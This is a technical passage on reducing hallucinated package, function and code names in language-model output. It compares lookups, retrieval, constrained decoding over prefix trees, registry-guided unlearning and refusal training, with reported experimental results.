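A lookup can show that a name is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. Asking the model again may not help, since models often repeat the same invented names.

Hillah and colleagues added a second check to catch invented names that somebody has since registered. It examines a package's age, number of releases, author and description. In 1,734 Python programs, it raised ten flags that a plain lookup would have missed, all for the same two packages. It gave them only about a 0.30 probability of being a problem, because legitimate new packages can look the same. A probability that low is enough to justify a manual review but hardly enough to block the installation.

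*Retrieval* supplies information before the model answers. A program searches a collection for entries that match the question and adds them to the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, tested it on five open models from 2023 and 2024, using another model to write programming tasks likely to provoke invented packages. They also tried asking each model to check and correct its own answer. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist:

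| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% |

Retrieval helped by at most 2.6 percentage points and made Qwen2.5-Coder slightly worse. CodeLlama's low rate with both remedies is misleading, because the model recommended only 228 real packages, down from 941 without any remedy.

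Retrieval can also do harm if the search finds the wrong entry, as Jain and colleagues found with cloud functions. Ordinary web pages can be wrong about the list, as some were about the apple core emoji. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an obscure item doesn't exist. Retrieval did much better with medical codes when models had to choose from the results, and software can enforce that restriction while the model writes.

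### Blocking names as the model writes

Before the software picks each token, *constrained decoding* removes every token that would lead to a name outside the list. The software finds these tokens quickly by arranging the list as a *prefix tree*, in which names that begin the same way share a branch.

Liu and colleagues give the example of `google-protobuf`, a name that models invent for the real Python package `protobuf`. Suppose a registry contains only `protobuf`, `google-auth`, `google-cloud-storage` and `google-cloud-vision`. With tokens simplified, the tree allows these steps:

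| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `protobuf` or `google-` |
| `google-` | `auth` or `cloud-` |
| `google-cloud-` | `storage` or `vision` |
| `google-cloud-storage` | end of the name |

The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. It then rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to one:

new P(t) = P(t) / (sum of P over all allowed tokens)

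After `google-`, the model might give `protobuf` a probability of 90%, `cloud-` 6% and `auth` 2% (these figures are invented). The tree blocks `protobuf` at this point, so `cloud-` rises to 75% and `auth` to 25%. The model can't write `google-protobuf`, but it also can't go back and write `protobuf`.

The order of the steps therefore affects the result. Suppose the model gave `google-` 0.6 and `protobuf` 0.3 at the start. After rescaling, it begins with `google-` two times in three and ends up with a wrong package. If the probabilities of whole names were rescaled instead, the correct name, `protobuf`, would be chosen at least 86% of the time, because it has a probability of 0.3 and the names that begin with `google-` have at most 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 between them. Some newer decoding methods correct for this distortion, but the usual method doesn't.

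Liu and colleagues built such a constraint from 706,618 PyPI names. It applies only to package names the model writes after `pip install`. The share of invented packages fell to zero for all five models, and answers took 7 to 28% longer. The design guaranteed the zero, because the constraint allows only names on the list and the researchers counted all of those as correct. They did not measure whether the models recommended suitable packages. Scores on a standard coding test did not change, but the constraint would rarely apply on such a test.

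The guarantee also depends on keeping the list current. By July 2026 PyPI had grown so much that a program still using the researchers' list would have blocked at least 150,000 real packages. Building the structure from an updated list takes only about 4 seconds for 700,000 names and 21 seconds for three million.

Long lists used to be harder to enforce. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, report that OpenAI's service accepts at most 1,000 values in such a list and that Google's Gemini fails at about 120, so neither can handle the emoji list. Their own program works out in advance which tokens are allowed at each point in the tree. It prepares a list of 100,000 strings in 67 milliseconds, so it could easily handle the 74,719 diagnosis codes of ICD-10-CM.

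The allowed list can also be narrower than the registry. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes recommendation systems that leave out items that are too old. A company could similarly allow only packages it has reviewed, which would protect it from newly registered malicious ones.

### When nothing on the list fits

If a user asks for a package that doesn't exist, a model constrained to the list has to name a real one instead, much as models write a unicorn when asked for the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. The real package may be worse than an invented name, because it installs without alerting the programmer to the mistake.

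Developers can add "none of these" to the tree as one more permitted answer. It has to be available before the model starts writing a name. In the example above, a model that has already written `google-` can no longer choose it.

Even when models can answer "None", they may not do so often enough. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests in English and Korean, each with a list of ten software tools. Each request appeared once with a suitable tool on the list and once without, and "None" was always an allowed answer. The constraint improved the choice of tools in all six combinations of model and language. But when no tool fitted, it significantly reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not significantly increase it in any.

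Making the models answer in a single line caused part of the loss. For the smallest model in Korean, this alone lowered the score by 20 points. The constraint then restored 19.5 points, mostly by making unreadable answers readable rather than by improving the model's judgement.

Xu and Bouyarmane's results also suggest letting a model reason freely and constraining only its final answer. On one test of sorting requests into categories, the constraint lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0%, but the model reached 73.8% when it could reason first. Constraints helped most where a model rarely gave a valid answer without them. On another such test, only 6.6% of Qwen3 1.7B's unconstrained answers were valid categories, and the constraint raised its accuracy from 4.8% to 24.8%, though it still chose the wrong category about three times in four.

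### Functions that exist in only one project

Programmers also call functions written for the current project, which a model can't have learned in training if the code is private or new. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models from 2023 on 200 pieces of code from Huawei. On average, 12.75% of calls to functions from public libraries were invalid, compared with 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. When the prompt listed the valid functions, 44% of the project-specific calls were still invalid.

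In one example, a Java project has a function called `setReact` that stores a value, and the matching function is called `willReact`. CodeLlama instead wrote `getReact`, the name Java programmers would usually use, even after retrieval had supplied similar code.

Their remedy is to build a new list for each call. A program analyses the project's source code to find which functions are available at that point, and gives the model this list with outlines of the related files, showing their functions without the details. It then uses a prefix tree of the valid names to constrain the call, including whether the function takes any arguments.

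The researchers tested this on 416 calls from 98 public Java projects created between mid-2023 and mid-2024. For the 221 calls in the first half of a function, the averages for six models were as follows (the third row is derived from the reported effect of the constraint):

| Help given | Invalid calls | Exactly the right call |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the unfinished function | 70% | 25% |
| retrieval of similar code | 56% | 38% |
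| project structure | 29% | 67% |
| project structure and constraint | 17% | 76% |

Most of the improvement came from the information about the project. The constraint lowered the rate of invalid calls by a further 12 percentage points, although one might have expected it to eliminate them. The published formula multiplies the scores of blocked tokens by zero instead of setting them to minus infinity. A blocked token can still have the highest score if every allowed token has a negative score, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

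The method added about 0.02 seconds per call, far less than retrieval did. On Huawei's own code and models, it reduced invalid calls from about 85% to about 25%. All the public models in these tests are from 2023. Current coding agents can search a project's files themselves, so their error rates without the method are probably lower.

### Training with the registry as judge

Training can reduce invented names even when no program is checking the output. Researchers fine-tuned two models on answers from which they had removed invented packages. When Liu and colleagues later retested these models, the share of invented names had fallen from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. But the share of programming tasks solved also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama.

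Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used invented names as well as real ones. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes programs for a set of prompts and lists the packages it would use.
2. A program looks up each name in a stored copy of PyPI.
3. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones and keeps all other text close to what the model wrote before.
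4. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it.

The quantity that training minimises is

1.00 × (loss on real names) + 1.25 × (penalty on invented names) + 1.00 × (loss on other tokens)

The penalty levels off once an invented name has become much less probable than it was originally, so training does not keep lowering its probability. Without the last term, the model's coding ability deteriorated severely.

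In two DeepSeek-Coder models from 2024, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for the one with 7 billion parameters and from 27.8% to 6.1% for the one with 16 billion. Average scores on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6% for the smaller model and fell from 77.4% to 73.2% for the larger one. Only rewarding real names, or only penalising invented ones, left about 12% of the smaller model's names invented.

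The test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that the improvement carries over to new wordings, but not to new tasks. They also don't show whether false rejections increased. Training rewards the real names that a model already writes, which could make it keep to popular packages and neglect obscure ones. Neither the invention rate nor the coding tests would reveal this.

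An attacker can also exploit the method by registering an invented name. The name then appears in the registry, so training makes the model recommend it more often. Such registrations are rare so far, but Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the stored copy of the registry for them. An older copy would contain fewer of them, but training would then make the model less likely to recommend legitimate packages that are newer than the copy.

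### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge without showing it any list. Ordinary fine-tuning may do the opposite, because it rewards a model for imitating answers that contain facts it never learned. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed such facts from the training answers. Before training the model, they asked it five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each question. They kept the claim if the model got it right on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. If too little of a training answer remained, they replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

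They then asked Qwen3 4B for biographies of 500 real people and checked its claims against Wikipedia:

| | Ordinary training | Training on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |

Unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, but supported claims fell by half. Since all 500 people exist, every refusal is a false rejection. The refusals were still fairly well chosen, because almost all involved people the ordinarily trained model made false claims about. The method also improved refusals on UnknownBench, a test that includes questions about non-existent concepts.

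Refusals learned from one set of examples often don't carry over to others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes models trained on 1,000 examples in which hallucinated answers were replaced with refusals and 1,000 in which correct answers were left unchanged. The models did not learn to refuse reliably on new hallucinations, and the study attributes this to the many different internal patterns behind hallucinations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that abstention transfers poorly between subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

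Reinforcement learning may preserve more correct answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model rewarded for declining unanswerable questions and for correctly explaining what was wrong with them. It declined more appropriately and still did well on answerable questions. But most of the unanswerable questions lacked necessary information, which a model can often notice from the question itself. A request about an invented package may contain no such clue. And if a model already makes the best use of its memory of a list, training it to decline can only reduce false acceptances by increasing false rejections.

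### Choosing a remedy for a list

How often a list changes, and whether an official version is complete, now matter more than its size:

| List | Size and rate of change | Official list | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 3,972, yearly | complete | look up the requested emoji before answering |
| ICD-10-CM codes | 74,719, yearly | complete | search, then a constrained choice that includes "none" |
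| PyPI and npm packages | millions, hourly | complete, but open to attackers | live lookup and a check of the package's record |
| Functions in one project | changes with every edit | the source code | analysis of the project and constrained decoding |
| Court decisions | very large, daily | incomplete | lookup, with missing cases treated as unknown |

Constrained decoding would not help with emoji, because the substitutes that models write are already real emoji. Most wrong statute citations are also to real laws, so a program needs to retrieve the text of the section for the model or a reader to compare with the claim.

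Constrained decoding could do harm with court decisions by preventing a model from citing a real case that the database lacks. A company that installs packages automatically may still prefer to allow only packages it has reviewed, even if this blocks real ones, because a malicious package could do far more damage than a missing one.

Training is most useful where a model must work without access to the list, for example on a computer with no internet connection. It suits lists that change slowly, since each new member requires more training. For package names, training can reduce the errors that reach a lookup, but it can't replace the lookup.
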